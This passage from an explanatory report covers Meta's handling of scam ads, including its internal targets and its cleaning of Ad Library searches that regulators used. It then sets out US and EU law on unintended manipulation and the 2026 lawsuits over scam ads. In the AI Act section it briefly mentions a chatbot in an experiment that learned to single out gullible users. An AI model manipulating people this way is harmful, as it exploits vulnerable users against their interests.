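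According to the documents, verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost Meta about $2 billion, and blocking advertisers as a result could cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue. Meta planned to announce universal verification in 2025, then cancelled the announcement. Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other measures. He also said that verified advertisers now supply 70% of Meta's revenue. In March 2026 Meta announced it would require more advertisers to verify themselves, as PPC Land (2026) reports.

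### Whether scams have fallen

Meta set its targets as shares of revenue, but its public figures are mostly counts of ads it removed. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The total could rise because Meta catches more scams or because scammers submit more. The 92% covers only ads that Meta removed, so scams it missed don't lower the figure.

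Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. Jonathan Bellack, a former Google employee quoted by PPC Land, objects that reports can fall because people give up on a tedious process. Meta's record makes this plausible. Its staff estimated in 2023 that people filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them.

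Meta also improved its results on a check that outsiders used. Japanese regulators searched its public Ad Library for scams, so staff identified the most common search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. One aim was to make such ads "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta also removed the ads from its platforms. The deleted ads were indeed gone, but the searches no longer indicated how common scams were in general.

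Outside figures from 2026 suggest that the problem remains large. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026), Meta removed about 5.9 million ads in 2025 after reports from one Lithuanian organisation, Debunk.org. Debunk.org estimated the ads' combined reach at 2.34 billion. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that millions of scam ads had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in a year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

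None of these figures shows whether Meta met its 7.3% target. A better measure would be the percentage of scams in a random sample of impressions. If reviewers found 200 scams among 10,000 impressions, the estimate would be 2%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points. Meta already publishes such a figure for violent and graphic content, and says it will release fuller data on scams.

### When Meta knew

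The scammers intended to deceive people. Nothing in Reuters's account suggests that Meta's engineers designed its delivery software to help them, so Meta may not have foreseen at first that the software would match scam ads with people likely to respond.

By 2022, Meta's staff knew about the scam ads, which one document classed as a "low severity" problem. An analysis from that year found that seven in ten new advertisers were promoting frauds, banned goods or poor-quality products. Stone says Meta regularly shuts such accounts down, some on the day they open, and has since expanded its anti-scam staff considerably. By late 2024, Meta had also estimated how many scam ads it was showing and how much it earned from them.

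The clearest evidence that Meta tolerated banned ads concerns advertisers in China, who supplied more than a tenth of its revenue. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads' share of that revenue from 19% to 9%. After Zuckerberg became involved, Meta paused the team's work and later disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. In February 2025, managers wrote that they would only try to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide, and that Meta was focusing on the most serious risks.

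In May 2025, Meta staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had produced $28 million in rule-breaking ads in one month. Asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, an employee said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Stone said that the figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

Meta's staff therefore knew by 2022 that scam ads existed, and by late 2024 they knew the scale. By February 2025 the company was knowingly tolerating at least some of these ads. These dates don't show what each executive knew. Rhode Island is now suing Meta, alleging that it profited from scam ads and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

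Reuters gives no date for the finding that people who click on scam ads see more of them, so it isn't clear how long Meta has known. Once it knew, Meta could have remedied the problem without banning anyone, by stopping its models from treating a click on a suspected scam as a sign of interest.

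## Legal responsibility for manipulation nobody intended

The main consumer protection laws in the United States and the European Union don't require proof that anyone meant to mislead. An advertiser can break them by running a misleading headline that won an A/B test, even if nobody looked into why it won. Intent and knowledge matter more when a regulator asks for penalties, or when someone tries to hold a platform responsible for another company's ad.

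### Deception in American law

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, an ad is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the advertiser intended to mislead anyone, or that the ad actually did.

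An ad can be deceptive even if most people understand it, as long as it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, a federal appeals court thought 10% or 15% of buyers would be enough. In the earlier example of two sign-up pages, 45% of the people who subscribed through the small-print page didn't know they would pay every month. That page would very probably be deceptive, regardless of how the company chose it.

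If an advertiser aims an ad at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It is less clear how this applies when the advertiser permits an audience of all adults and the platform's software shows the ad to people who believe in miracle pills, though the advertiser never targeted them.

What a company knew affects how much it pays. To win civil penalties for a breach of one of its rules, the FTC must show that the company knew its conduct was deceptive and against the rule, or that the circumstances imply it knew. This is partly why evidence of what Amazon knew mattered in the Prime case.

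### Unfair practices in EU law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a similar test. An ad is misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Courts must be able to stop such practices without proof of intention or negligence. In a 2015 case, the Hungarian cable company UPC had given one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The EU's Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice even though the mistake was unintentional and affected only him. On that reasoning, a misleading headline could also count as one even if software had arrived at it by accident.

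The directive gives extra protection to groups who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a practice is likely to distort only their behaviour, courts judge it by its effect on an average member of that group, provided the group is clearly identifiable and the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect. For example, a miracle-cure seller can foresee that software that targets likely buyers will find credulous ones, but a shoe seller could hardly foresee that its ads would reach people who exercise compulsively.

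### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems outright. It covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so an effect that nobody wanted can count. Several further conditions must also hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
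- These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to bring back the requirement of intent that "effect" removed. The European Commission interprets it more broadly in its 2025 guidelines, under which a system can be manipulative without any human intending it, for example because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earned good ratings from people. The chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which learned to single out gullible users, would fit this description. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a judge could read "purposefully" more literally.

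Most ordinary advertising falls outside the ban. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. According to the guidelines, using AI to personalise ads to people's preferences isn't inherently manipulative. The harm condition excludes many other cases. An unwanted $20 subscription would probably not count as significant harm to the subscriber, but losing one's savings to a fake investment would.

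The neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(b) may matter more for ad delivery. It covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and doesn't contain the word "purposefully". One example in the guidelines is an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial trouble. Software that found the same people without using postcodes could do the same harm, though it would be harder to prove.

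### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

The Digital Services Act regulates platforms, not advertisers. Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that this ban excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 25 therefore adds little protection against a misleading checkout page.

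Platforms must also label each ad, name whoever paid for it and disclose the main factors that determined who sees it. They may not profile minors for ads, or target ads at anyone by profiling based on sensitive data, such as health or religion. Some scholars argue that using information people have volunteered is not profiling. Solarova and colleagues reply that the GDPR defines profiling by what a company does with data, not by how it got the data. Their reading is more useful for trained models, which may learn to find people with insomnia from what those people read at three in the morning, even if no field in the data is labelled "insomnia".

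The Act's broadest rule applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must regularly assess the systemic risks from their services, including risks to consumers and to people's health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment must cover the systems that select ads. This rule is well suited to unintended harm because a regulator can act on the overall pattern of harm without proving that anyone intended it. The Commission made its preliminary finding against Meta over scam ads under this Act.

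Liability for the content of a particular ad is a separate matter. EU law generally protects a platform from liability for what others post unless the platform knows about illegal content and fails to act. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose this protection by taking an active role, such as optimising how offers appear or promoting them. But in a 2021 case about YouTube, the court held that automatically recommending videos to suit users' interests doesn't by itself give a platform knowledge of illegal content. Ad optimisation resembles both cases because it promotes offers and automatically chooses which ones to show each user.

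### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions on it. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with rules that apply directly in every member state. For some breaches across several countries, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

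Article 10 would ban any business with an online interface from designing it in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A company could therefore break the rule by using a page that won an A/B test, even if nobody knew why it won. The proposal also lists ten practices that would always be illegal, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). A regulator would not have to argue about the effects of these practices.

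The proposal would also extend consumer law to engagement. Continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*), so a regulator could object to a feed that keeps people scrolling even if they buy nothing. The proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September, would also put "addictive design" into the operative rules of an EU law for the first time (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act* that such designs "predictably stem" from business models driven by engagement. If they are right, companies will find it hard to call the results unforeseeable.

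For features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, though, the main requirement is an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models. Of the people in its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in to such features. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the digital rights group EDRi, worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence even when a feature is manipulative.

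The new definition of vulnerability includes any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's circumstances. But "gravity" sets a high bar. Domínguez de Olazábal says exhaustion and loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure, and many ordinary cases of either might not qualify.

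The rule on ad targeting has a larger gap. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in Article 12, which covers only minors and sensitive data. Businesses also don't have to process extra data to find out whether someone is a minor. An advertiser whose software finds compulsive gamblers without labelling them as such would therefore not break Article 12 unless it used sensitive data. The general ban on unfair practices might still apply.

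According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU law already deals with these harms. They are partly right, because the current directive often prohibits deceptive pages. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts this but replies that such pages have spread anyway because regulators must prove each one unfair through a complex assessment. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent consumer losses of €13.7 billion a year, including lost time.

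### Section 230 and the neutral tool

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives American platforms a defence that their advertisers lack. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection doesn't apply if the service was responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information.

The leading case on this distinction concerned Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that a service helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to filter listings. The court held that the site had no immunity for this, but that it was immune for whatever users wrote in an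 open comments box, because the box was a neutral tool.

Choosing who sees a scam ad looks fairly neutral by this test. In the earlier auction example, the miracle pills and the specialist insole got the same score, and the pill ad was unlawful because of the seller's claim. So the platform can argue that it treated honest and dishonest ads alike, although this equal treatment also led to the harm.

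Courts disagree about whether selecting content for users is the platform's own act. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit treated a website's recommendations as neutral tools. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect it.

Writing tools are harder for platforms to defend. If a platform's software changes "may help you fall asleep" to "fall asleep every night", the platform has supplied the misleading part itself. But when Jeff Horwitz of Reuters tried Meta's tool, the impossible promise in the ad came from him. Under the Roommates.com test, a claimant would have the strongest case if the software had added or strengthened a false claim. The platform could still be responsible if the advertiser approved the text, because more than one party can be responsible for developing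 it.

Knowing about a scam doesn't by itself remove the immunity, so the internal documents that Reuters obtained don't defeat Meta's defence. But knowledge can contribute to liability. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), LeadClick, a marketing network, had paid affiliates who promoted weight-loss products through fake news sites. A federal appeals court held that a company is liable if it knows of a deception and either takes part in it or has the authority to control it. The court also refused LeadClick immunity, partly because it had told affiliates how to edit their pages.

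### The 2026 cases over scam ads

Several claimants have argued that Meta's AI tools make it a co-author of scam ads. In a 2025 case, users said that Facebook ads had led them to WhatsApp groups promoting a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters drive up a share price and then sell. *Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case early under Section 230, reasoning that if the allegations were true, Meta had played too large a part in creating the ads. The judge later dismissed it because federal securities law overrode the claims.

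Two proposed class actions over nearly $30 million in losses also failed on this ground in July 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. Meta won these cases without a ruling that its tools are neutral.

Three people who lost money in crypto scams brought another class action in San Francisco in September. They allege that Meta and its co-defendants "actively participate in, assist, and encourage" the creation and targeting of scam ads, as MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reports. They also say that fraudsters can use Meta's tools to make hundreds of ad variants optimised to reach vulnerable people, and that Meta knew or should have known this. If the court finds that the securities law that ended the earlier cases doesn't cover these crypto investments, it may have to decide the question about AI tools.

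Other rulings and signals have favoured Meta. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit over property ads that fraudsters had placed on Facebook (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026). In August, Meta invoked Section 230 against a suit over fake investment ads that used real advisers' faces, after the claimants had conceded a key point (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026). That month, in a similar case brought by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated, a judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

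Some claimants rely on Meta's promises instead. The Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that Section 230 doesn't block a claim that Meta broke a contract with its users. In an appeal now before that court, Facebook users who lost money to fake ads argue that Meta "has the capacity to combat deceptive Facebook ads" (MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026)). Meta replies that its terms don't commit it to the "impossible task" of protecting users from all misleading content. It argues that when it says it will take "appropriate action" against harmful content, it is warning users that it may remove their posts (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)). The dispute is about what Meta agreed to do, so the court could decide it without considering how ad delivery works.

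The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta in Washington, DC, in April. In July it urged the judge to reject Meta's reading of Section 230, writing that Meta might prefer "sweeping immunity, but that is not the law" (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)).

Rhode Island's suit, filed on 22 October, is the first by a US state against Meta over scams, although Santa Clara County in California brought a similar one in May. The Rhode Island suit combines both approaches, as Stanciuc reports. The state alleges that Meta told users it was keeping them safe while profiting from scams, and that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers. One ad in the complaint promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The number of versions suggests automated writing or testing, but doesn't show whether Meta's software or the advertiser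 produced them.

The state wants penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor. Meta disputes the Reuters reporting behind much of the complaint and says it fights fraud aggressively. The case is at an early stage.

### Verdicts over engagement

Claimants have had more success against the design of social media. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that in June Meta asked the judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. The argument depends on whether a court can separate a feed's design from the posts in it. That is easier for autoplay, which works the same way whatever the video, than for a ranking system,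 which holds people's attention by choosing particular videos.

A claim that ad delivery is defective would face the same difficulty. A claimant could object to a general feature, such as treating a click on a suspected scam as a sign of interest. But the harm still depends on what the ads say, and Meta would no doubt argue that the scammers are responsible for that.

### Proving the effect of an unexplained choice

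A woman's deception claim against a supplement seller does not depend on whether anyone at the platform can explain why its software showed her the ad. She needs only the ad, the terms of the offer and evidence of how people understood them.

A past buyer of miracle pills can use statistics to support a claim that the platform's delivery system caused her loss. Suppose one adult in 100 has bought such pills before. If the platform chose its audience at random, these past buyers would receive about 1,000 of every 100,000 impressions. If they actually receive 50,000, the software's targeting accounts for 98% of those impressions, and very probably for hers. If they receive only 1,500, it accounts for 33%. In an ordinary civil case she must show that the software was more likely than not the cause, so it would have to more than double her group's exposure. Courts have used similar reasoning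 in cases about toxic chemicals. A regulator seeking penalties for a whole campaign might not need to prove what caused any one person's loss.

This calculation requires the platform's delivery records and a comparison with random delivery. American claimants can usually demand such evidence only if their case survives an early motion to dismiss. A successful Section 230 defence at that stage therefore ends the case before anyone outside the company can measure what the software did.

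The calculation also wouldn't show that the software exploited the woman's gullibility. As in the audits of clickbait, lower competing bids could explain the pattern, so she would also need the platform's predictions and evidence of who misunderstood the offer. To prove negligence, she would have to show that the platform should have expected this and could reasonably have prevented it. Complaints, refund records and internal tests could help, and she could use them without explaining why the software chose her.
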